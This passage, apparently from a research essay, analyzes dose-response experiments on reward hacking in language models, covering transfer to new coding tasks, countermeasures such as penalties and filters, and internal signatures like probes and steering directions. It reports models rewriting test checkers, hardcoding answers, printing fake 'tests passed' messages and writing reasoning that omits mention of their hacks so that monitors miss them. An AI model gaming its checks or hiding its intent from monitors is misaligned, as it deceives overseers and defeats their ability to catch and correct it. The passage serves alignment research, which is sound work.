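| New programming problems, same flaw | 40% | 40% |
| Early exit repaired, another flaw left open | 20% | 2% |
| Essays scored by counting keywords | 12% | 2% |
| False reports about its own testing | 6% | 16% |
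| Harmful advice | 2% | 20% |
| Average of the last four tests | 10% | 10% |

The averages are identical, so a plot of the average against the dose would be flat. But the model with 2% planted examples exploits any flaw it can find and otherwise behaves fairly well, while the model with 20% uses only one exploit and has become dishonest and harmful in general. A countermeasure designed for one model would probably fail on the other.

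Measuring a profile takes more training runs than measuring an average, because averaging over tests evens out some of the chance variation between runs. Yudelson and Ivanov note that misalignment in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments appeared especially on the tests for disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, but not reliably across models or runs.

### Transfer in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to hack in Countdown-Code would also cheat on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. They showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then used a second model, GPT-5-nano, to check whether each solution had copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer chosen to pass them. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels (Cohen's kappa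 between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before any training, and in 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41%. The rate for Qwen3-8B was still 3% after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised it to 17%. On LeetCodeDataset, the final rates were 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for the other two.

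Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both hacked almost every time in Countdown-Code, but one cheated more than twice as often as the other on HumanEval. Models that show the trained behavior at similar rates may therefore behave differently on other tasks, at least when they start from different weights.

The models also cheated in a new way. In Countdown-Code, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to rewrite the checking function so that it accepted anything. On one HumanEval problem, it had to find the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*. The correct answer to both visible tests was 1, so it wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment that this was to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues infer a general disposition from this switch. The inference is plausible, but both of the judge's criteria describe hardcoding, so the reported rates don't measure how often the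 models also tried to edit the tests.

The rates also depend on how well the models solve problems honestly, because failed solutions don't count. Khalifa and colleagues chose this measure so that a model that fails every test would not look honest. Suppose a model passes the visible tests on 60 of 100 problems honestly and on 2 by hardcoding, a cheating rate of 3%. If training reduces the honest passes to 10 and raises the hardcoded ones to 6, the rate rises to 38%, although the model hardcodes only three times as often. In a dose-response experiment, researchers should therefore also report cheating as a share of all attempts.

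Khalifa and colleagues measured transfer before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but these stages are not doses of one boost because they involve different kinds of training. They also trained small models on data with 5%, 10% and 20% hacks, but report no HumanEval or LeetCodeDataset results for them, so that sweep shows how the dose affects the rate of hacking but not how it affects generalization.

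### Whether the way of boosting affects breadth

A profile can help distinguish a collection of tricks from a general drive to earn reward. Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning alone to train GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, on a varied set of coding environments. Both models then cheated more in environments they had not trained on, including programming tasks that are impossible to pass honestly and a chess match that a model can win by cheating. In a maze task, however, they rarely searched the files for the reward function, but exploited it when they found it. They often stopped after trying one exploit.

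Cheating increased most on tasks that resembled training and on tasks where it was obvious how the score was calculated. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive to earn reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a reward to game. The models also showed almost no broader misalignment, including in tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of hacks and a mild preference for using them.

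A model with a strong drive but little skill at finding flaws would also have an uneven profile, and Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that limited capability is part of the explanation. A researcher could check by repeating the tests with the flaw pointed out. If the model then cheats everywhere, it lacked skill. If it still cheats only on tasks like those in training, it probably learned separate tricks. (Pointing out a flaw is itself a hint, so an untrained model should take the same tests for comparison.)

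In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), as summarized by Yudelson and Ivanov, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on toy conversations where the assistant games a grading rule, often in tasks unrelated to computers. The models then cheated in unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones that called for more blatant cheating. Some, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

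When Yudelson and Ivanov repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Betley and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 both became broadly misaligned. Learning to hack through reinforcement learning did not have that effect on the same two models. The training method probably matters, but the behavior in the fine-tuning data also differed from the hacks that reinforcement learning rewarded. To separate the effects of the method and the behavior, a researcher could collect the hacks that a model discovers in reinforcement learning, fine-tune a fresh copy on them until it hacks as often as the first model, and compare the two models' profiles.

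In a sweep that plants examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, models learn to cheat mostly from reward at low doses and mostly from imitation at high doses. If imitation has broader effects than learning from reward, misalignment on distant tests will rise with the dose even among models that cheat equally often. Broad misalignment at high doses would then be poor evidence about the original model, which had no planted examples to imitate.

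### The same countermeasure at every dose

To measure the response to suppression, the researcher applies one fixed countermeasure at every dose and records how much cheating falls. Even if the mechanism is unchanged, a countermeasure that removes 70% of the cheating at one dose need not remove 70% at the others. A pharmacological model of blocking drugs explains why the percentage can vary.

Many drugs work by binding to a receptor and activating it. If A is the concentration of such a drug, a common formula for the response is

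Response = Emax × A / (EC50 + A)

where Emax is the largest possible response and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. A competitive blocker binds to the same site without activating it, so it takes more of the drug to produce the same response. The dose ratio, DR, is the factor by which the required concentration rises. For a blocker at concentration B, *Predicting compounds that interact with the 2 known agonist-induced conformations* gives it as

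DR = 1 + B/K

where K is a constant that measures how tightly the blocker binds. A blocker at concentration K doubles the amount of drug needed. The factor is the same for every size of response, so on a logarithmic dose axis the whole curve moves sideways and keeps its shape and its maximum.

Schild analysis, named after the pharmacologist Heinz Schild, tests for this pattern. Rearranging the equation gives

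log(DR − 1) = log B − log K

so a plot of log(DR − 1) against log B should be a straight line with a slope of 1. If K is 10 nanomolar, blocker concentrations of 10, 100 and 1,000 nanomolar give dose ratios of 2, 11 and 101, and DR − 1 is 1, 10 and 100. *Murine startle mutant Nmf11 affects the structural stability of the glycine receptor* reports such a test for strychnine, a poison that blocks receptors for the neurotransmitter glycine. At three concentrations of strychnine, the slope was not significantly different from 1, as expected for a purely competitive blocker.

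Results that don't fit this pattern suggest that the blocker acts somewhere else. For example, a blocker that disables the receptor from another site often lowers the maximum response, because more of the drug can't displace it.

The next table applies this to the coding model with invented numbers. The planted fraction is the dose, and the cheating rate is the response. Without a countermeasure, the rate follows the drug formula with an Emax of 90% and an EC50 of 4%.

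| Planted fraction | No countermeasure | Reward penalty | Filter that stops half of all cheating | More time to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| 2% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 4% |
| 4% | 45% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| 8% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| 16% | 72% | 45% | 36% | 68% |
| 32% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 79% |

With the penalty, the model needs four times as many planted examples to reach any given rate of cheating. It cheats 18% of the time when 4% of the examples are planted, instead of 1%, and 45% of the time when 16% are, instead of 4%. This effect is the same at every dose, even though the penalty removes 71% of the cheating when 1% of the examples are planted and only 25% when 32% are. A researcher who compared only those two percentages could mistake the drop for evidence that the boosted model cheats for a new reason that the penalty doesn't reach.

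The filter halves the whole curve, including its maximum. This is also compatible with one mechanism, since the filter acts on finished programs and catches the same share of them at every dose.

With more time to think, the dose ratio falls sharply as the dose rises, which matches neither pattern. At 4% planted examples, the model with extra time cheats 9% of the time. The model without extra time would reach that rate with only 0.44% planted examples, so the dose ratio is 9. The ratio drops to 2.3 at 8% and 1.1 at 32%. This abrupt change suggests that thinking time prevents one kind of cheating, such as using the early exit as a fallback, and that another kind has largely replaced it at high doses.

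### Where the analogy with training fails

Training can produce a sideways shift too. Under replicator dynamics with selection of strength s, t steps of training multiply the initial odds of cheating, O, by e^(st). The final cheating rate is therefore

O / (O + e^(−st))

This is the drug formula with a maximum of 1 and an EC50 of e^(−st). If a penalty lowers s to s′, the initial odds needed for any given final rate rise by the factor

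DR = e^((s − s′)t)

The factor doesn't depend on O, so the curve moves sideways without changing shape if the horizontal axis is the initial odds on a logarithmic scale.

The slope of 1 does not apply to reward penalties, however, because it comes from molecules competing for a fixed number of binding sites. With s = 0.1 and 69 steps, a model needs initial odds of about 0.001 to reach a cheating rate of 50%. A penalty that halves s raises the required odds to 0.032, a dose ratio of about 32. A penalty twice as large reduces s to zero and raises the dose ratio to about 1,000. In a Schild plot, the line through these two points has a slope of about 5, even though the mechanism is the same throughout. Researchers studying a training penalty should therefore check whether the dose ratio is the same at every cheating rate, and ignore the slope.

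Even this check depends on the growth rule. Under plain policy gradient or the square-root rule for GRPO, weakening selection has the same effect as stopping training earlier, which changes the curve's shape as well as its position. In these cases, the fairest comparison is with a simulated curve that uses the same growth rule and the weaker selection.

A blocker and a drug also settle into a steady balance, whereas a model keeps changing during training. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that strongly forbade reward hacking. The hacking rate dropped at first but soon recovered, because hacking still earned reward. The measured suppression would therefore have depended mainly on when they measured it.

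Schild analysis can mislead in pharmacology as well. *Antagonism of propofol anesthesia by alkyl-fluorobenzene derivatives* reports two compounds that counteract the anesthetic propofol and produce roughly straight lines in a Schild plot. But the researchers declined to call them competitive blockers, because the slopes were above 1, the curves did not shift in parallel, and general anesthetics act on many targets, whereas the analysis assumes one. A language model that can cheat for several reasons also fits that assumption poorly.

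### Countermeasures at a single dose

Khalifa and colleagues tried four countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the fine-tuning data in which 1.2% of the examples were hacks:

- a warning in the prompt against editing the tests, in a mild and a strict version;
- a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 on the reward for each hack;
- inoculation prompting, with a training prompt that described the loophole and how to use it;
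- a filter that removed every hack from the data before fine-tuning.

The warnings, the penalties and the filter all brought hacking below 20%, but they had different effects on honest performance. The strict warning reduced the true reward to zero, while with the mild warning it settled near 40%. A low hacking rate is poor evidence of a selective effect if the model has also stopped solving problems. With the penalties, the true reward kept improving throughout training, and it ended highest with the filter, at about 78%.

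After inoculation prompting, both the model and Qwen3-8B hacked almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the hacking depended on the prompt. As with other conditional behaviors, only tests with prompts similar to the training prompt could show how completely the hacking had disappeared.

Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, and the effect extended to other tasks. As the penalty increased, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. These results give a dose-response curve for the countermeasure, but at only one dose of the boost. Calculating a dose ratio would require the same curve at other planted fractions.

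Such a comparison would also have to account for how well each model solves the problems, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and can cancel a penalty completely. Khalifa and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts. If a group contains two hacks and six failures, each hack has an advantage of 1.7 whether it earns the full reward of 1 or only 0.25 after a penalty of 0.75. If one of the failures is replaced by a correct solution, each hack's advantage is 1.3 without the penalty and 0.2 with it. (These figures leave out a small reward for correct formatting.) The penalty therefore discourages hacking only on problems that the model sometimes solves honestly. If models at higher doses solve fewer problems because their fine-tuning data contained fewer honest solutions, the same penalty will work less well on them, even if they hack for the same reason.

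*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tests similar countermeasures on a hack that needed no boosting. In its coding environment, Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that runs the tests. The untrained model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning without hints or planted examples, it passed by overwriting the tests on 79% of problems. The researchers then repeated the training with a monitor that flagged hacks. In some runs they penalized the flagged rollouts, and in others they excluded them from the update.

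With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0%. Screening kept it at 0.9%, but the rate was slowly rising. Screening didn't remove rollouts in which the model solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests, so this behavior could continue to spread.

How well penalties suppressed hacking depended on more than the monitor's accuracy. The researchers made one monitor wrong 10% of the time, and the three runs that used it for penalties averaged 15% hacking because one of them learned to hack. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it kept hacking at 0% in every run. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that comes before the hack. If so, it is more useful as a countermeasure than its accuracy at recognizing hacks suggests.

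In most runs, hacking was either fully suppressed or ended at a rate of 40% to 60%. The average over seeds therefore mostly reflects the share of runs in which the countermeasure failed. If that share rises gradually with the dose, the average will rise smoothly even though hacking is either frequent or nearly absent in each run. A researcher should therefore plot every run separately.

Inoculation prompting also gave mixed results in Qwen3-4B. Some runs rarely hacked once the researchers removed the prompt, while others had learned the hack almost completely. In Countdown-Code, where planted examples had taught the model to hack, the technique worked almost perfectly. The models, tasks and prompts all differed, and any of these could account for the result, so the comparison doesn't show that planted hacking has a different mechanism from hacking that a model discovers by itself.

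The suppression readout requires crossing several doses of a boost with several countermeasures, and none of these experiments did that. The compute required may be one reason. With six doses, five seeds, four training countermeasures and a control without any, a researcher would have to train 150 models. Applying the countermeasures to finished models would take much less compute. A researcher could run each of the thirty models in the basic grid on the same problems with a warning in the prompt, with more time to think, and with a filter that blocks the exit line. This is also closer to the pharmacologist's experiment, because the countermeasure doesn't change what the model has learned.

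### When a countermeasure changes the measurement

A countermeasure can make cheating look rarer without reducing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

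If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. This drop is much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking terms, so the model probably used fewer of these terms even when it still discussed the hack. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, hacking language stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop.

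A researcher who counted cheating by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the countermeasure in Google's run worked. The size of this error could also depend on the dose. At high doses the model cheats more often, so a penalty on its reasoning is applied more often, and the model may learn sooner to omit the incriminating words. The countermeasure would then seem to work better as the dose increases, and the researcher might mistake the resulting break in the dose-response curve for a change in the mechanism of cheating.

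Checking the solutions themselves avoids this problem because, unlike a word search, it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its intentions. For the coding model, the researcher can rerun every program that passed, using a repaired grader, and count those that now fail. The count will include some programs that don't exploit the loophole but have bugs the original tests missed, so the researcher needs to compare it with the count for a model trained without the loophole.

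## Tracking internal signatures across doses

Models that match on both generalization and suppression may still compute their answers differently, and at low doses they cheat too rarely for a reliable comparison. An internal signature helps with both problems because a researcher can measure it on every response, including the honest ones. The main difficulty is showing that the signature is related to why the model cheats.

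### Four instruments

The simplest tool is a linear probe. The researcher records the activations *h* at one layer while the coding model writes honest and cheating programs, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that w·h + b is positive for cheating programs and negative for honest ones. By this measure, two doses have the same signature if a probe fitted at one dose still separates cheating from honest programs at the other.

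A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labeled examples, to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. If all models share one dictionary, "the same signature" means that the same features become more active at every dose.

A steering direction is usually the average activation during bad responses minus the average during good ones. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes. Ablation removes the part of the activations along the direction, replacing *h* with h − (h·d)d, where *d* is the direction scaled to length 1. Researchers compare directions from two doses using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

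Researchers can also use cosine similarity to compare the changes that training made to the weights. These comparisons need a realistic baseline. Two random vectors of 5,120 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examines a model with activations of that size and reports a similarity of 0.11 for randomized adapters matched to the real ones. The three misaligned models reached 0.90.

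Of these measurements, only steering and ablation test causation. Steering tests whether a direction can produce the behavior, and ablation tests whether the model needs that direction to produce it. A direction can control a behavior even when correlational measures barely detect it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a "reckless advisor" direction that raised a score for reckless advice by 12.8 points when added to the original model, and lowered it by 9.2 points when subtracted from a badly trained one. Yet the same direction hardly distinguished the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and the weight changes from training were almost perpendicular to it, so a researcher who relied on weight similarity would have missed it.

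It is also easy to mistake an unrelated feature for part of the mechanism. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features that shifted furthest in misaligned models had no apparent connection to alignment and represented things like the structure of the prompt. Such a feature could rise smoothly with the dose without affecting the misbehavior.

### OpenAI's mixture experiment

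The best-known dose series for a causal feature comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and insecure code, then searched for the features behind the emergent misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They measured how much fine-tuning raised each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts, picked 1,000 features with large increases, and steered the original GPT-4o with each. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

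The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

For the dose series, the researchers used 6,000 examples in every mixture and varied the fraction that were bad. One set of mixtures combined secure and insecure code, and the other combined correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect health advice but did not appear until 75% insecure code, where the misalignment was mild. In both sets, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

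The mechanism seen at high doses may already have been at work at 5%, but too weakly to show. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The steering experiments used models trained entirely on bad data, so they don't show whether the extra activity at 5% affected anything the model wrote.

The observed zero also doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If a model gave one answer to each of 44 prompts and none was misaligned, its true rate could still be as high as 6.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Sampling each prompt many times narrows the range, but only for those 44 prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports that low overall rates can hide large shifts in particular behaviors.

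Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found such a case when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but it was more willing to sabotage oversight and to give answers it could only have found with tools it didn't have. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in its honest counterpart. But steering the original GPT-4o with that feature did not increase deception about tools, while steering with another feature, related to lying, did. So the toxic persona feature's higher activation was a sign that the model had changed, but it didn't account for the whole change.

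A model can also score above zero for misalignment while showing a different internal signature. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers written by people, it sometimes gave misaligned answers, mostly when its output was becoming incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active. They concluded that this was probably a different effect. They could not have told the two effects apart from the behavioral score alone.

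The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 further training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1%, which the researchers attribute to one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also kept writing more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, even though its broad misalignment had mostly disappeared.

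### How a gradual change can look like a threshold

A feature's activity can rise steadily while the behavior it drives seems to begin abruptly. Suppose the activity follows a bell curve across answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer is misaligned whenever the activity exceeds 4. Each percentage point of bad data raises the average activity by 0.04.

| Bad examples | Average activity | Misaligned answers |
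|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.007% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 3 | 16% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% |

A researcher who sampled 400 answers per model would almost certainly see no misalignment at 5%, probably none at 25%, and about nine cases at 50%. Misalignment would seem to start between 25% and 50%, though nothing changes abruptly there. If bad health advice raised the activity faster than insecure code did, misalignment would appear at a lower dose, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, even if the mechanism were the same for both.

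If this account is right and one feature is responsible for all the misalignment, the feature's average activity should predict the rate of misaligned answers in the same way at every dose and for both kinds of data. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that this relationship would hold exactly, because the models trained on insecure code differed from the others in which features were active and in how they misbehaved.

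Researchers can also adjust the internal quantity directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same text after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, and the differences in its activations defined a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model's activations in increasing amounts produced misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The weights were identical throughout, so the slow start and steep rise did not involve a newly learned mechanism.

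### A dose series for reward hacking

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, ran a similar series on reward hacking. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were ordinary instructions. Their monitor combined sparse autoencoders with linear classifiers, and they trained it only on models from the two extremes, 0% and 100%. Its average score on the mixtures rose with the dose in all three model families, almost steadily in Falcon and Llama but leveling off at high doses in Qwen.

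This is a real test across doses, since the monitor was built without the mixtures. But a monitor built from the extremes can detect only the difference between them. Suppose fine-tuning at 10% shifts a model's activations by 0.3 units along the monitor's direction and by 0.9 units along a perpendicular direction that barely changes at 100%. The monitor would show a weaker version of the high-dose signature, even though most of the low-dose change was along the perpendicular direction. To rule this out, the researcher should compare the whole shift at each dose, not just its size along one direction. In this example, the cosine similarity between the low-dose shift and the monitor's direction is only 0.32.

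The models at the two extremes also differed in their training data. One group had learned from reward hacking conversations and the other from general instructions, so some of the score may reflect the style of the data rather than hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the monitor agreed fairly well with another model's judgments of the answers, but they did not remove the signature to see whether hacking stopped.

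Averaging also hid a difference in timing. In Falcon models trained at 5% and 10%, the hacking score rose late in the chain of thought, while at higher doses it was more even throughout. The heavily trained models may have been ready to hack from the first word, in which case only the strength of the signature changed. The late rise could also mean that lightly trained models turn to hacking only after some reasoning, like the coding model that cheats as a fallback. Steering at different points in the reasoning could help distinguish these explanations.

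### The dispute over sudden internal turns

Some researchers have reported abrupt internal changes. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues made fine-tuning as simple as they could by using a rank-1 adapter, which keeps the original weights frozen and adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix. One vector determines what the adapter responds to, and the other determines what it adds to the activations. Because there are only two vectors, researchers can follow the direction of each throughout training.

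To detect a turn, they compare where a vector was *k* steps earlier with where it is *k* steps later, both relative to its current position:

c(t) = cos( v(t−k) − v(t), v(t+k) − v(t) )

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. c is 0 for a right-angled turn and 1 for a complete reversal. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that the adapters learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, across several model families and sizes. The transition was visible both in the vectors and in how misalignment responded to scaling.

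Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and trained the model in three phases, either risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe. They ran both orders with a rank-1 adapter and with a rank-32 adapter spread over the whole network. At many points in training, they measured behavior by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

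The rank-1 adapter turned sharply at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but the turn did not coincide with a change in misalignment. No such turn stood out in the later phases, where c went up and down repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

Differences in answer length explained part of the behavior. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of risky training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. This suggests repeating OpenAI's realignment experiment with matched lengths, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which involved a different model and different data.

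The experiments by Turner and colleagues are good evidence that an abrupt turn can accompany emergent misalignment when a very small adapter learns from one dataset in one continuous run, but they don't show that the turn causes the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* shows that such turns are not a dependable sign of misalignment, so they can't serve as an internal signature without further checks. Its evidence against any link is weaker because the paper covers one base model and mainly one dataset and, as reported, compares a turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 setting.

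A delay between the internal change and the behavior could also explain why they did not coincide. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes earlier work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behavior changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly training pushes on the weights. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task before any emergent misalignment appeared.

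Noise may account for some of the turns themselves. If a vector drifts steadily but also moves at random from batch to batch, c is roughly

−D²/(D² + N²)

where D is the distance it drifts in *k* steps and N the typical size of the random movement. When the two are equal, c is −0.5, the same as for a genuine turn of 60 degrees. A spike might therefore appear just because the drift slowed down. Rao and colleagues left out the smallest movements, which helps, but a longer window would be a better check. With *k* four times as large, the drift grows fourfold and the noise only twofold, so c falls to −0.8 if the path is really straight.

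Other evidence suggests a gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased logarithmically as training loss fell, with some fluctuation.

Each of these experiments follows one model over training steps rather than comparing models across doses. A sudden turn in every run is compatible with a single mechanism at all doses, but it can still create a break in a dose-response curve. If the turn comes at step 180 with 20% planted examples and at step 400 with 2%, a researcher who stops every run at step 300 will find two quite different signatures. Training the low-dose model for longer would show whether it eventually makes the same turn.

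### One direction, two ways of hacking

A signature can also persist while the visible strategy changes. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on coding problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. For about ten steps, both models often replaced the tests with new ones, but failed because their own programs could not pass them. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until around step 25. Because these rarely succeeded, the models went back to overwriting the tests, this time with a function that only printed a message saying everything had passed. The pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models.

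How soon the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn from correct solutions. Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that counted in each update, and the stricter the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking.

The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other described doing the job properly. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence gave a "shortcut" direction. The models' average score along this direction rose with the hacking rate, and hacking attempts scored higher than honest ones. Scores along directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking much less closely.

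In a dose series, counting strategies and tracking a direction can therefore give different answers. Classifying the hacks would show that the models had changed their method, while the shortcut score alone might show only an increase in the same behavior. Both could be right, because the direction represents something more general than either trick. Comparing the scores of early hacks with those of late hacks would help, since the average over all attempts mostly reflects how many of them are hacks.

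There is moderate evidence that this direction causes hacking. Wu and Tang removed the direction's positive part from the activations while the models generated their training attempts. The final hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama. Another method, which reduced the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores, lowered the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%, respectively. Wu and Tang think removal worked less well because the models could learn to hack without the blocked direction. If so, the direction contributes to hacking but is not essential to it.

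### Signatures that drift

Comparing a probe's readings across doses assumes that a given reading means the same thing in every model. Wu and Tang checked this by extracting their directions again after reinforcement learning, and found cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals. That is reassuring, but it shows only that the models still represented the same sentences in the same way, and their representation of hacking could have changed.

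Something like this happened to the linear probe in the Qwen3-4B experiments described earlier. The researchers had fitted it to the original model's activations, where it distinguished hacks from other programs almost perfectly, but it was only about 80% accurate during training. In runs where a model learned to hack despite a monitor, whether a probe or another language model, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish.

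Much of the drift in the probe's reading may come from learning to hack, which changes how the model represents hacking, rather than from pressure to hide it from the monitor. Another researcher had the trained models process a fixed set of hacking transcripts. The probe's reading dropped by 0.17 even in a model trained without a probe, and by 0.25 in one trained with a probe penalty. The model trained without a probe also endorsed overriding the evaluation in 10 of 20 quiz questions, up from 6 before training, and the one trained with the penalty did so in 14. In the Price equation, a change on fixed text belongs to the transmission term, so training changed more than how often the models hack.

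The same researcher also fine-tuned the original model, without reinforcement learning, on hacking transcripts it had written when prompted to. The probe's reading fell by 0.13. Planting examples also means fine-tuning on hacking transcripts, so a larger dose may make the model hack more but make each hack register less strongly on the probe. The average reading could then rise, level off and fall across doses even if the computation that leads the model to hack stays much the same.

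For the coding model, the researcher should therefore use two probes at every dose. The original probe, applied to a fixed set of honest and cheating programs, shows how far the signature has drifted. A new probe, fitted at each dose, shows whether the model still distinguishes the two kinds of program. If the original probe fails and the new one works, the model still encodes the distinction, but in a different way.

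### Removing a high-dose direction at a low dose

The strongest test of a shared signature is a causal experiment across high and low doses. The researcher finds a direction in the coding model with 20% planted examples and confirms that removing it reduces cheating, then removes the same direction from the models with 2%, 1% and 0%. If cheating falls in those models too, they and the high-dose model rely on something in common. No one appears to have published this test across doses of a single boost.

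The closest experiments swap directions between models trained on different data. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. The swap mentioned earlier from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* had the opposite result. Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

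These opposite outcomes show that the test can distinguish between models and that a direction changes easily. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and from odd aesthetic preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.80, but when the same medical advice was rewritten as code, its direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found low similarity between directions from different domains. A researcher running a dose series should therefore keep the format of the planted examples fixed, or the direction may change for reasons unrelated to the dose.

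If removing the high-dose direction suppresses the behavior at high doses but not at low ones, the two models may have different mechanisms, or the low-dose direction may only be somewhat rotated. Removing the low-dose model's own direction helps distinguish these cases. If that works and removing the high-dose direction does not, the models depend on different directions. If neither works, the low-dose model may produce the behavior in several ways. In the Qwen2.5-14B experiments, keeping the persona directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment eventually returned under continued training even while the researchers constrained the features they had linked to it.

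If removal works at both doses, the researcher needs to check that it didn't work just by damaging the model. The Qwen2.5-14B model that trained without the persona directions also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed its capacity to play any bad character. For the coding model, removal should leave honest performance unchanged, and removing a random direction that normally carries as much of the activation should have no effect on cheating.

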